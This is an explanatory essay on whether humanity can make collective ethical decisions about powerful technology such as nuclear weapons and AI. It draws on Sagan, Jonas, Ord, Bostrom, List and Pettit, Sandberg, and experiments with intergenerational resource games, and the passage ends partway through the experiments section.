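# The "ethics of the adolescent species": can humanity make collective ethical decisions about powerful technology?

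## The comparison of humanity with an adolescent, and the argument built on it

The "ethics of the adolescent species" is a label for moral questions about how and on what grounds humanity should decide what to do with powerful technology, and whether people can make such decisions together at all. The label comes from a comparison with adolescents, who gain an adult's strength some years before an adult's judgment. A number of scientists and philosophers think humanity is in much the same position. Their first example was nuclear weapons, and they have since added climate change, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

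The wisdom gap is the distance between what humanity can do and how well it judges what to do. People dispute whether this gap exists. Those who claim it does are mostly concerned with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They usually ask for a collective ethical decision, which is a choice that people make for a whole society or for humanity, on grounds of right and wrong, and that binds those who could act against it. A treaty that outlaws a weapon because its signatories think nobody should use it meets this definition. A physicist's private refusal to work on weapons does not, because it binds nobody else. Nor does an agreement between governments to cut tariffs, which is binding but hardly made on moral grounds.

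### From Sagan to Amodei

The usual wording, "technological adolescence", comes from the American astronomer Carl Sagan, who used it in *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a 1978 essay about listening for radio signals from other civilizations. Sagan wrote that humanity was passing through such a period, and listed its dangers, including nuclear arsenals, national hatreds, food shortages and unintended damage to the environment. He argued that any civilization humanity could hear would very probably have far more advanced technology, so a single message would prove that at least one civilization had survived this period.

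Sagan returned to the subject about ten years after his television series *Cosmos*, in a commentary titled *Our Technological Adolescence* in a later transcript. By then the Cold War was ending, and governments had begun to cut their nuclear stockpiles and protect the ozone layer. Sagan welcomed these changes, but said that some 50,000 nuclear weapons remained and that the steps to protect the atmosphere were "too small and too slow".

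The philosopher Hans Jonas had made the underlying point earlier, without the image. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1973) wrote that older systems of ethics assumed that moral rules concerned neighbours and contemporaries, that the good or harm in an act lay close to the act, and that nature was too large for anyone to damage. He argued that modern technology has made all of these assumptions false. The effects of what people do together now spread over the planet and far into the future, they add up, and many are irreversible. Each generation acts in a world that the previous one has altered, so experience is a poor guide. Jonas concluded that the power to act had outrun "our power to foresee and our power to evaluate and to judge". These are two separate shortfalls, one of knowledge and one of moral judgment, which later writers tend to combine under the word "wisdom".

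Immanuel Kant's rule is to act only on principles that everyone could follow without contradiction. Jonas argued that this rule cannot forbid sacrificing humanity's existence for the happiness of the present generation, because a person can will that without contradicting himself. He proposed a different rule: act so that genuine human life can continue permanently. He addressed it to public policy, because no private person's conduct works on that scale. He then faced a political problem that nobody has since solved, which is that governments answer to present interests, and people who do not yet exist cannot vote, lobby or complain.

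Other versions of the comparison followed. Stanford Magazine's *Wisdom Gap* (2012), a short extract from a website on nuclear risk, likens humanity to a 16-year-old with a new driving licence and a 500-horsepower Ferrari. In *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the AI researchers Luccioni and Bengio wrote of a "wisdom race" between technology and judgment, and imagined a world in which children could get nuclear bombs.

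Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, has made the fullest case, in *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that nuclear weapons made humanity able to destroy its own future, while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". He thinks that over the next few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or very probably lose everything it could have become.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applied the comparison to AI in January 2026. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which a panel asks an astronomer what single question she would put to an alien civilization. She would ask how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei thinks AI that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields could be only a year or two away, and he doubts that existing social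 and political systems are mature enough to handle it. Because his company builds AI systems, he knows them closely and has a stake in what his readers conclude.

### How well the comparison fits

In his 2020 article *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, Ord takes a typical species to last about a million years and puts the age of *Homo sapiens* at about 200,000, which corresponds to age sixteen in an eighty-year life. In a talk from the same year, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, he applies the scale to politics. A four-year election cycle shrinks to about four hours, so a visionary who thinks three elections ahead is planning for half a day. If the life is eighty years long, the cycle is nearer three hours.

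The result depends entirely on the assumed lifespan of a million years, which Ord says is not an upper limit. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years. If humanity lasted as long, it would now be about thirteen days old on the same scale. In *The Precipice*, Ord places humanity in its "earliest infancy" when he measures it against the time the Earth will stay habitable. If humanity died out next century, it would already be very old, so nobody can know its age on this scale without knowing how long it will last.

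The comparison is also open to a biological objection. An individual animal develops along a more or less fixed path from birth to adulthood, but the evolution of a species doesn't end in an adult stage. The million years is an average time to extinction, so it can't be used to work out when a species should mature.

The largest difference, which Ord admits, is that humanity has no "caring guardian" and must learn alone, whereas adults keep the young away from dangers they do not yet understand and give them freedom gradually. John Gibbons notes the same difference in his Irish Times review of *The Precipice* and finds Ord's confidence in the outcome partly wishful. Adolescents also have adults to copy and know roughly what adulthood involves, but humanity has no such models. Sagan in effect hoped to find one through a message from the stars, which he suggested might contain instructions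 for reaching maturity.

This matters because the image encourages some unwarranted optimism. Most adolescents survive to adulthood, partly because their brains mature without any effort on their part. A reader who takes the comparison literally will expect humanity to improve with time too, but the arithmetic of lifespans doesn't support that expectation. Ord would reply that he uses the image to show how rash humanity's present conduct is, and that humanity's age hardly matters for that purpose. He calls patience and prudence "civilizational virtues", which assumes that a civilization can have character traits. The comparison describes the wisdom gap vividly, but evidence that the gap exists has to come from elsewhere.

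### The argument in four premises

Without the image, the argument runs like this:

1. Technology now allows people to do irreversible harm on a large scale.
2. Using such technology well requires collective ethical decisions.
3. Societies make these decisions badly.
4. Their ability to make them grows more slowly than their power.

Therefore serious mistakes are likely, unless power grows more slowly or judgment improves.

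None of the writers above lists the steps this way, though Ord comes close to holding all four. Each premise is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

Ord supports the first with arithmetic. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural plagues. If these had carried even a 1% chance of extinction per century, the probability of surviving them all would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore be much lower than 1% per century. For the present century, which also has man-made dangers, Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe at about one in six. If that rate held, humanity would have about a 48% chance of lasting four centuries (5/6 to the fourth power).

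A long record supports the first figure, but the second is Ord's own estimate. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that people in this field must work from the best available evidence because they cannot run the experiment many times. The premise would be weaker if there were good reasons to believe that civilization would recover from the worst cases. Ord concedes that nobody is sure a nuclear war or extreme warming would cause human extinction. But the premise as stated requires only large and irreversible harm, which is a much weaker condition than extinction.

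The mathematician John von Neumann challenged the second premise in a 1955 essay on surviving technology, which Nielsen (2024) quotes at length in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*. Von Neumann saw the danger as clearly as Sagan did, but he expected no general cure and put his trust in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". The premise would fail if dangerous technologies regularly became safe through better engineering, professional habits and piecemeal rules, with nobody ever deciding for everyone. It is strongest where one defector is enough to cause the disaster. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has worked on AI, calls a cheap and simple method of mass destruction a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one today, but if somebody published one, many small, correct decisions would not make up for a single bad one.

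One could answer the third premise with cases in which societies decided well. Countries worked together to eradicate smallpox. Luccioni and Bengio cite the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which the United States never signed. American companies stopped making the mines anyway because the treaty had attached a stigma to them. On the other side, the body that oversees the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's, as Gibbons reports from *The Precipice*. Individual examples do little to settle the question, since either side can find more. Failures also tend to leave more evidence than successes, because little seems to have happened when people prevent a catastrophe.

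The fourth premise has the least support. Ord, Luccioni and Bengio all assert that wisdom lags, but none of them measures it. "More slowly" is also hard to define, because power and judgment have no common unit. One way to compare them is through expected harm, which is the chance of a serious mistake multiplied by the damage it would do. If a new technology makes the possible damage ten times as large, the chance of a mistake must fall to a tenth to keep expected harm the same. On this reading, the premise is that the chance of error has fallen too little to offset the growth in damage. History could provide evidence against this if the time between the first serious warning about a technology and a binding decision were getting shorter from case to case, which would suggest that societies are learning.

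The conclusion does not strictly need this fourth premise, either. A species that can do irreversible harm and decides badly will eventually do some, even if its judgment keeps pace with its power. The fourth premise adds that the danger is growing.

### Ignorance, bad values and failure to cooperate

To say that societies "decide badly" covers at least three different things.

Sometimes people do not know the facts. Governments had been building nuclear arsenals for almost four decades when Sagan and his colleagues worked out, in 1983, that smoke from burning cities might darken and chill the planet. In other cases people know the facts but hold bad values, as slave-owning societies did. Sometimes people know the facts and largely agree about what would be right, but still fail to do it together. For example, governments that all want a stable climate can spend years disputing which should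 cut emissions first.

These problems need different remedies. Research helps with ignorance but does little to change a slave-owner's values. Moral argument may change people's values, but it will not reassure a government that expects its rivals to cheat. Saying that humanity lacks "wisdom" does not identify what should change unless the speaker also specifies which problem is meant.

Ignorance about the effects of new technology creates a problem called the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, people could still change its course cheaply, but they know too little about its effects to know what to change. Once the effects are plain, factories, jobs, laws and habits have grown up around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. Carbon emissions, for example, began as a minor side effect of industry, and by the time their importance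 was clear, whole economies ran on coal and oil. Jonas had already stated half of the dilemma when he wrote that predictive knowledge falls behind the technical knowledge that gives people their power to act.

Existential risks make the dilemma worse. Ord pointed out to Fitch that humanity has mostly learned by trial and error, and that visible failure both shows what went wrong and creates the political will to fix it. An existential catastrophe would give humanity no chance to learn from it or put it right. Jonas thought ignorance of the ultimate consequences was itself a reason for restraint. But Ord grants that institutions determined never to fail might become so protective that they shrink humanity's future in another way. Amodei similarly worries that regulation can backfire, and that it coerces people who doubt the risk and may turn out to be right.

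Failure to cooperate often comes from a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. Suppose that ten countries could each give up a dangerous technology. Giving it up costs a country 3 units of wealth and makes each of the ten safer, a benefit worth 1 unit to each. A country that gives it up pays 3 and gets 1 back, a loss of 2 whatever the other nine do, so each country keeps the technology, even though none is ignorant or wicked. Yet if all ten gave it up, each would pay 3 and receive 10, a gain of 7.

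A fine of 3 units for keeping the technology would change the result, because every country would then do better to give it up. This is why the definition of a collective ethical decision includes the power to bind. New information can also change the result. If each country discovered that its own restraint was worth 4 units of protection to it instead of 1, it would have reason to hold back even alone. Some apparent failures of cooperation therefore come from a lack of knowledge, and governments that seem to be cheating one another may only disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

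Amodei's essay gives a clear real example. If one company declines to build powerful AI, he writes, others will build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. He saw no way to enforce an agreement or to persuade those states to stop. The reasoning has the right structure, but two of its assumptions are open to question. The first is that each party gains from going ahead, which would be false for any party that expected the technology to ruin it too. The second is that an agreement cannot be enforced, but whether governments could build the means to enforce one is a large part of the dispute. The mine treaty that Luccioni and Bengio cite affected companies in a country that never joined it, although mines were never worth trillions of dollars a year.

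### "Has not" and "cannot"

The argument above concerns what societies do, not what they are able to do, and the writers disagree about the latter. Jonas came closest to saying that humanity cannot decide well. He wrote that technology now forces people to make choices that require supreme wisdom, which human beings in general do not possess. He thought modern people were even worse placed because they doubt that there is any objective value to be wise about. Ord makes the weaker claim. Human action causes the greatest risks but can also reduce them, and he insists that "our choices can still make all the difference". Amodei's position is between these two. He believes that humanity has the strength to pass the test, but in January 2026 he also believed that stopping or substantially slowing the technology, one obvious way to pass it, was not feasible.

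A single clear success would refute the claim that humanity cannot make collective ethical decisions about powerful technology. It would barely weaken the claim that humanity usually does not, which is all the argument needs. Even a long run of failures would not establish "cannot", because the societies that failed may have lacked some institution that others could build. Ord suggests a few to Fitch, including seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords for people who would speak for future generations.

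### The optimists' reply

The best case against the third and fourth premises starts from a puzzle that Nielsen describes. Over the past four centuries, science and technology have increased what one person can do, for good or ill, more than in any earlier period. If power without wisdom leads to disaster, those centuries ought to have become steadily more dangerous. Instead, violence between individuals has fallen, and most people are far safer than their ancestors were. Ord also reports that people in the poorest countries now live longer than people in the richest countries did before industrialization.

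One explanation is that societies produce safety. Laws, policing, professional standards, shared norms and a wider sympathy for strangers have together increased it faster than technology has reduced it. Nielsen admits that treating safety as a quantity sounds odd, but it lets him ask useful questions, such as when and why societies supply too little of it. On this account, judgment has not only faltered but also grown along with power, in institutions that people do not usually call wise.

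Nielsen does not think this will continue by itself. He expects superhuman AI to speed up the discovery of destructive methods, and the only defence against some of them may be to leave the relevant branch of science alone. Markets do not supply every kind of safety and sometimes work against it. He is impatient with enthusiasts who enjoy the benefits but treat safety as somebody else's job. He proposes speeding up work on safety and new capabilities together, which he calls "coceleration".

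The historical record is weaker evidence here than it first seems. Societies developed much of their safety in response to accidents, as when boiler explosions led to boiler inspections. Learning from recoverable disasters is little evidence of how people will manage a disaster that leaves no survivors. An optimist can answer that people also learn from close calls and small accidents, and that they sometimes act on a forecast alone, though how often they do so is an empirical question.

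### Four tests

Finding out requires asking the same questions about different kinds of cases, including cases that went well. Four questions follow from the failures described above.

- Did people notice the danger in time? "In time" means before the harm was irreversible and before so much depended on the technology that changing course was out of reach. Noticing has to include somebody with the standing to put the matter on an agenda. A correct warning in an unread journal does not count.
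- Did they argue the moral question openly? A society can restrict a technology for reasons of cost or military advantage without anyone asking whether its use is right. This test looks for public argument about right and wrong, in which the people who would bear the consequences, or somebody speaking for them, have a part.
- Did they reach a binding decision? Declarations and voluntary pledges fall short if those who could do the harm remain free to do it.
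- Did they keep it? Here the things to look at are how long the decision lasted, whether anyone could detect cheating, and whether it survived changes of government and a rise in the rewards for breaking it.

Which of these tests a case fails is more informative than how many it fails. Failing the first suggests ignorance, failing the second suggests neglected or bad values, and failing the last two suggests mostly a lack of cooperation. The tests concern how people decided, so a society could pass all four and still have banned something harmless.

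## Whether humanity can count as a decision-maker

People who say that humanity handles powerful technology badly often speak as if it were a single agent. Ord does so explicitly in *The Precipice*, where he calls humanity a "group agent" comprising "all of us over all time". *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (Anders Sandberg, 2025) starts from this passage.

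A group agent is a group organized so that it can form beliefs and aims of its own and act on them. A company usually qualifies because its board chooses a plan, its staff carry it out, and the plan can outlast everyone who voted for it. People waiting at a bus stop do not qualify, even if they all want the same bus. If humanity is more like the people at the bus stop than the company, it has never made a decision, good or bad, about nuclear weapons or anything else.

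The word "humanity" makes this hard to see because it is ambiguous. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns shows in *'Humanity'* that philosophers use it both for all the human beings now alive and for something like a corporate entity, which continues while its members come and go. She points out that Ord's "our future" and "our potential" include her, although she is forty, can expect to live about 43 more years and will probably make no great discovery. Neither sense supplies an obvious decision-maker. The billions of living people have no common procedure for making decisions, and the dead and the unborn could not take part in one. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which survives the death of its trees, but a forest can't make decisions, so persistence alone doesn't make something a decision-maker.

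### Three states vote on a technology

Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, asked how a group can hold a rational set of views when each of its members does. Legal scholars had noticed in the 1980s that a court with several judges can fail to do this, even when each judge's views are rational. A group making decisions about a technology can fail in the same way.

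Suppose three states agree to ban a technology if it is dangerous and cannot be made safe, and otherwise to allow it. They then vote.

| | Is it dangerous? | Is there no way to make it safe? | Ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | yes | yes | yes |
| State B | yes | no | no |
| State C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

All the states agree that the technology should be banned if it is dangerous and cannot be made safe. Most think it is dangerous, and most think it cannot be made safe, yet most vote against the ban. The majority's answers contradict one another even though each state's answers are consistent. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. A majority accepts each of the three reasons for doing so, yet all three vote against it.

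The dilemma gives power to whoever sets the agenda. The technology is illegal if the chair asks the states to vote on the two reasons and lets the conclusion follow, but legal if the chair asks only about the ban. A state that expects a vote on the reasons can also vote dishonestly. State B opposes the ban, so it would do better to deny that the technology is dangerous. Only State A would then vote that it is dangerous, and the ban would fail.

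Other rules have the same defect as majority voting. List and Pettit set three conditions for a fair procedure: it must work for any consistent views the members might hold ("universal domain"), give every member the same weight ("anonymity"), and settle every question in the same way, based only on the members' votes on that question ("systematicity"). They proved that, when questions are linked as these are, no procedure meeting all three conditions can guarantee a rational group view. By "rational" they mean that the group takes a side on every question, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted.

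The table shows why. Three statements have two supporters each: "it is dangerous", "there is no way to make it safe" and "these are not both true". A procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike must accept all three or reject all three, and the group contradicts itself either way. The contradiction is plain if it accepts them. If it rejects them, it must still take a side on each question, so rejecting the third statement means accepting that the first two are both true, even though it has rejected each of them.

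### What a group has to give up

A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to relax something. List and Pettit think that four ways of doing so are workable.

Members can bring their views closer together before they vote. They do not have to agree, as long as they can line up from left to right so that, on every question, everyone who answers yes is on one side and everyone who answers no is on the other. The states in the table cannot line up this way, but they could, in the order A, B, C, if C came to believe that engineers could make the technology safe. The majority would then hold exactly B's views, that the technology is dangerous but fixable and should stay legal, although the states would still disagree on every question. List and Pettit leave open whether discussion reliably brings members' views into line like this.

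Members can also let one person or a small panel make the final decision, but then they are no longer treated equally. Companies do something like this when they rely on directors to keep policy coherent, though shareholders can revolt.

If members vote only on the reasons and let the conclusion follow, they no longer treat all questions equally. This works only if they agree on which questions are the reasons. A state whose economy depended on the technology might instead start from the conviction that a ban was unthinkable, and infer that there had to be some way to make the technology safe.

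Finally, a group can leave a question open unless a large majority agrees on the answer. For *k* linked questions, requiring a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* always avoids contradiction. With three questions, the majority must be more than two-thirds, so fewer than a third of the members dissent from each accepted answer. At least one member must therefore agree with all the accepted answers, and that member's views are consistent. But among three states, more than two-thirds means all of them, so the states in the table would leave every question open.

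This last method is closest to how governments deal with one another now, since a treaty generally binds only the states that join it. List and Pettit warn that most groups run this way would be unable to get anything done. Leaving the question of a dangerous technology open also favors those who want to develop it, because they remain free to do so.

A group could in theory just tolerate contradictions, but List and Pettit reject this because contradictory judgments can hardly guide action.

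The result explains how a group can have a view of its own without having a mind. If the three states vote on the reasons, the group will ban a technology that two of them want to keep legal. The ban is the group's position because its members accept the voting procedure, even though most of them oppose the ban. Such a group also has to stay consistent over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. By September, those promises limit what it can decide about cutting other spending. Humanity as a whole has no body that keeps track of its commitments in this way, though some groups within it do.

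Pettit went on to argue, in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), that a group is fit for blame only if it faces significant choices, can recognize the relative value of its options, and can choose in light of those values. Businesses, universities and churches routinely meet these conditions. Humanity faces significant choices, and many people can compare the options, but it is doubtful that humanity can act on the comparison. This matters because, as Pettit pointed out, a group can be fully responsible for something even when its members have good excuses. Sandberg observes that nobody really wants climate change and nobody could cause it alone. If no group agent caused that kind of harm, perhaps nobody is fully to blame for it.

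### Sandberg's case for civilizational virtues

Ord was cautious about ascribing virtues to humanity, and allowed that they might only be a useful way to diagnose its weaknesses. Sandberg, a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, tries to show that humanity could really have them.

He first distinguishes the virtues of a group's members from those of the group itself. Calling the Romans virtuous may mean only that most Romans were virtuous, whereas saying that Rome expanded virtuously describes what Rome did as a whole. Science is a good example of group virtue. Its institutions and routines weed out many of the biases and mistakes of individual researchers, so the scientific community can be more truthful than its members. The community needn't be conscious to have this virtue.

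Philosophers disagree about how much motive matters to whether a group is virtuous. Miranda Fricker requires the members to commit to a good end because it is good, and to achieve it reliably. Donald Beggs requires only stable good behaviour. Sandberg applies both views to markets, which can produce general prosperity even though the traders care only about their own profit. A market would be virtuous by Beggs's standard but not by Fricker's. The same disagreement would arise over a government that gave up a weapon only because it cost too much. One of this report's four tests looks for open moral argument, so it follows Fricker's view.

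Sandberg defines a civilization as a cohesive, long-lasting, highly coordinated social structure that changes its surroundings in an organized way and for reasons that persist. He defines a civilizational virtue as any acquired trait (one a civilization can learn and lose) that either has good results or is valuable for its own sake. The definition leaves out motive, but Sandberg adds that people may care how the good behaviour came about. His example is the growth of environmental concern. Scientists noticed certain risks, activists and intellectuals brought them to the public, and organizations debated them and responded with laws and treaties.

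The definition of a civilization poses a difficulty because it requires a high degree of coordination, which people doubt that humanity has. Sandberg accepts that people can dispute whether a single human civilization exists yet, but replies that one may come to exist. That reply is enough for his claim that such virtues are possible in principle, but it does not support criticizing humanity for lacking them today.

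Sandberg also has to deal with two opposite objections.

On one view, general laws of economics, sociology or ecology determine the course of history whatever anyone intends. The Victorian writer Winwood Reade called man a free agent as an individual but "as a species the offspring of necessity". Societies may be like a gas, whose molecules move in complicated ways but whose pressure follows a simple law. Sandberg answers with the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because ideas shape it and nobody can predict an idea before somebody has it. Small events can also have large effects. The financial order that followed the Second World War came out of one conference at Bretton Woods in 1944, and depended on who was there and on a fair amount of chance.

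The opposite objection is that history is only a series of such accidents, too disordered for the result to be called reasoned. Sandberg replies that people build institutions to reduce uncertainty, and that institutions can coordinate action on a very large scale, as the Catholic Church did in medieval Europe.

Both of Sandberg's replies are fair, but they establish less than he needs. He compares social change to an earthquake, which can begin with the slip of a single crystal grain. This shows that history is hard to predict, but not that reasons guide it, since nobody chooses an earthquake. The medieval Church shows that a large part of humanity can act together, but leaves open whether all of humanity can.

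An autonomous agent has to control its actions through reflection, and Sandberg calls humanity's present capacity for this "questionable". Institutions let people reflect together, but in a world of separate states, institutions have too little control over what people then do. He also cites a few cases of coordinated global change, including the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He treats autonomy as a matter of degree, since people with conflicting impulses can still be autonomous, and suggests that humanity is slowly gaining it. AI might help by extending people's ability to coordinate, if it became a real part of human reflection.

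### Patience, prudence and technological stewardship

Some ordinary virtues have no counterpart in a civilization. Sandberg thinks a civilization cannot be temperate, for example, because it probably feels no pleasure to moderate. Three of the virtues he does consider bear directly on technology.

Patience is a willingness to act or wait for long-term benefits despite a nearby temptation. People measure their patience against their own lifespans, so a civilization could be impatient even if everyone in it were patient by that standard. Victorian Britain debated whether to leave coal in the ground for later generations. A Briton who burned coal to build a house for his grandchildren was patient in the ordinary sense, but patience on the scale of a civilization might have required him to leave it unburned. That kind of patience can leave living people worse off, and somebody has to decide that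 they should make that sacrifice.

Ord uses "prudence" to mean humanity's care for its own survival. Sandberg notes that Aristotle meant something broader, the ability to govern oneself by reason. Sandberg also discusses caution, which means avoiding extreme risks, and courage, which means taking risks in proportion to their benefits. To be cautious or courageous, a civilization must know that it could end, what might end it, and what is valuable about continuing.

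Technological stewardship means developing and using technology so that people benefit and do little unintended harm. Sandberg counts bans on certain toxic chemicals and the regulation of nuclear power among past examples. He adds that good aims are not enough, and that stewardship includes creating mechanisms that make the better course feasible when incentives favour a worse one. Stewardship comes closest to a collective ethical decision as defined here, because it includes the power to bind. The doubt about autonomy is also most serious here, because a society can show some patience through habit and custom but cannot exercise stewardship over a technology if anyone who disagrees is free to keep developing or using it.

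### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Sandberg takes his description of the present world order from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, or beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he asked readers to imagine that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Physics happened not to allow this, and Bostrom credited luck, not careful policy, for humanity's survival.

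His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or something as bad, such as a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features:

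- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states think their vital security is at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

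Bostrom did not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's standard is very demanding. Suppose that each of 200 states has a 99% chance of keeping to a ban in a given year, independently of the others. For carbon emissions this would be a great success, and Bostrom agrees that it would be tolerable if a few polluters slipped through. But if a single breach could cause a catastrophe, all 200 states must comply, and the chance of that is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. The default condition therefore shows only that humanity cannot at present decide reliably in cases where one defector is enough to cause a catastrophe.

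Bostrom's remedy was much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance above them. At the extreme, everyone would wear a device that sent video and sound to monitoring stations. He calculated that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He offered no overall judgment on whether such powers would be worth having, and described how despots or an intolerant majority could abuse them. But he doubted that the world could safely wait for a clear threat before creating them, because agreements can take decades and a dangerous discovery may come with little warning.

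These powers would not have to be legitimate to work. Bostrom wrote that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he had called a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top a "singleton", which could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, but it could be good, bad or neutral. When one state goes wrong, others can compete with it, take in its refugees or show its citizens a better way to live. If a singleton went wrong, the whole world would suffer and there would be no other states to correct it.

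Sandberg writes that a singleton might be very good at reducing risk and still be "a profoundly unvirtuous state", because it would not necessarily deliberate well. A united humanity could carry out its decisions, but they might be terrible, so a world government would not by itself close the wisdom gap.

### Whose values count as humanity's

Until humanity has a procedure for making decisions, somebody else has to say what it wants. In *Democratising Risk* (2021, revised as a book chapter in 2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the people who have taken on this role. They focus on the most influential school in the study of existential risk, in which they include Bostrom and Ord, and argue that it speaks of humanity as a whole but relies on values that few people hold: that the best future contains the most total well-being, that people should explore ways of becoming more than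 human, and that effects on the distant future outweigh nearly everything else.

Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes the first of these values. The field's research centres are mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from the very rich.

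Cremer and Kemp also object to how existential risk is defined. Bostrom's original definition covers any permanent failure to reach advanced technology. They point out that by this definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair life without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Ord's term, humanity's "potential", is vaguer, but someone still has to say what that potential is before anyone can say what threatens it. When Ord writes that "we" will have time to think once humanity is safe, they ask who "we" are. They ask the same about Bostrom's surveillance scheme, which some people would welcome and others would find appalling. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they then kept.

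The best reply starts from Cremer and Kemp's concession that most people would probably agree that extinction should be avoided. Opposing the death of everyone alive requires no unusual philosophy, so a campaigner who asks only for protection against extinction is not presenting a small group's values as everyone's. Cremer and Kemp also want these choices to come from wide public deliberation, so they too believe that very large groups can make them. They object to people who answer on humanity's behalf without consulting the public.

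That answers the objection about the aim, but much less so about what people should sacrifice for it. People who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree about whether to give up a promising medical technology, or how much privacy to surrender, to make it slightly less likely. Cremer and Kemp's objection still applies to anyone who claims that "humanity" would accept a particular trade.

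Someone might also answer that the living are an unrepresentative minority if humanity includes everyone who will ever exist. This is Jonas's problem of people who cannot vote, and appeals to it can justify a great deal. Mike Gregory and Kritika Maheshwari argue that institutions strong enough to protect the distant future from present voters, such as expert panels that can veto elected officials, are incompatible with democracy. Future people cannot confirm or deny what others say on their behalf, so appealing to them does not remove the risk that a small group's values will be mistaken for everyone's.

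### What "able to decide" can mean

Taken literally, then, the claim that humanity decides badly is false, or at least premature. But the argument about technology does not need a single decision-maker. In a useful sense, humanity can decide about a technology if those who could do the harm have, or could set up in time, a procedure that produces a consistent answer and makes enough of them comply with it.

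How many are "enough" depends on the technology. If only a few large factories can make a dangerous chemical, an agreement among a few governments may be enough. If anyone with basic training could make a deadly virus at home, an agreement would have to bind almost everyone, and Bostrom's pessimism would be hard to reject. Humanity may therefore be able to decide about one technology but not about another in the same year.

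Bodies much smaller than humanity can make the decisions. A treaty organization with voting rules, inspectors and a budget can be a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, even if it deals with only one kind of weapon. It may not need a higher authority to enforce its decisions either. Bostrom imagined a moral code that tells its followers to favour others who follow it. Once enough people had adopted the code and could tell who was following it, outsiders would gain by joining. He meant a code for the whole world, but governments could apply the same principle to a single technology by offering better trade terms to countries that gave it up.

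Whether humanity could set up a procedure in time is the hardest part to judge. Sandberg expects slow progress, in which people use today's institutions to build slightly better ones. Bostrom's worry about timing applies here, since a procedure that is ready ten years after the discovery is no use. Where governments could have built or joined a procedure and chose not to, the blame falls on them and on those who supported the choice, and there is no need to blame the whole species.

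## Experiments in which groups decide for their successors

History rarely shows what a society would have done if it had decided by a different procedure. Experimenters can test this on a small scale by putting similar groups in the same situation and giving only some of them a binding vote or a clearer warning. Strangers playing for small sums are very different from governments, but these games can distinguish ignorance, bad values and failure to cooperate more clearly than historical cases can.

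### The intergenerational goods game

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced a game in which players gain nothing by leaving resources for their successors. Five players form a "generation" and share a pool of 100 units, from which each may take between 0 and 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills and passes to five new players. If they take more, it stays empty and every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance that the game continues, so it lasts five generations on average.

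A player's earnings depend only on what that player takes, so a purely selfish person takes 20 whatever the others do. The generations together earn much more through restraint. Their total averages 250 if each generation takes 50 units, compared with 100 if the first takes everything.

Suppose three players want 10 units each and two want 20 each. If they all take what they want, they take 70 in total and the pool is gone. In another version of the game, each player proposes an amount and all five receive the median, which is the middle amount when the proposals are put in order. Here the median is 10, so the group takes 50 and the pool survives.

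Hauser and colleagues started 20 pools under each set of rules. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them 50 cents for taking part and up to $1 more depending on the game. When players chose for themselves, 68% took 10 units or fewer. Even so, only four of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation were still full. Two were full in the third generation and none in the fourth. With the median vote, every pool survived until its game ended.

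A rough calculation shows why the vote made such a difference. If 68% of players are restrained and groups form at random, the chance that all five members of a group are restrained is about 15%, but the chance that at least three are is 81%. Majority rule would save most pools in any one generation even if nobody changed their behaviour, but a pool would have only a 35% chance of surviving five generations. Players were also more restrained under the vote. 88% proposed 10 units or fewer, which raises the chance of a restrained majority to about 99% and the chance of surviving five generations to 93%.

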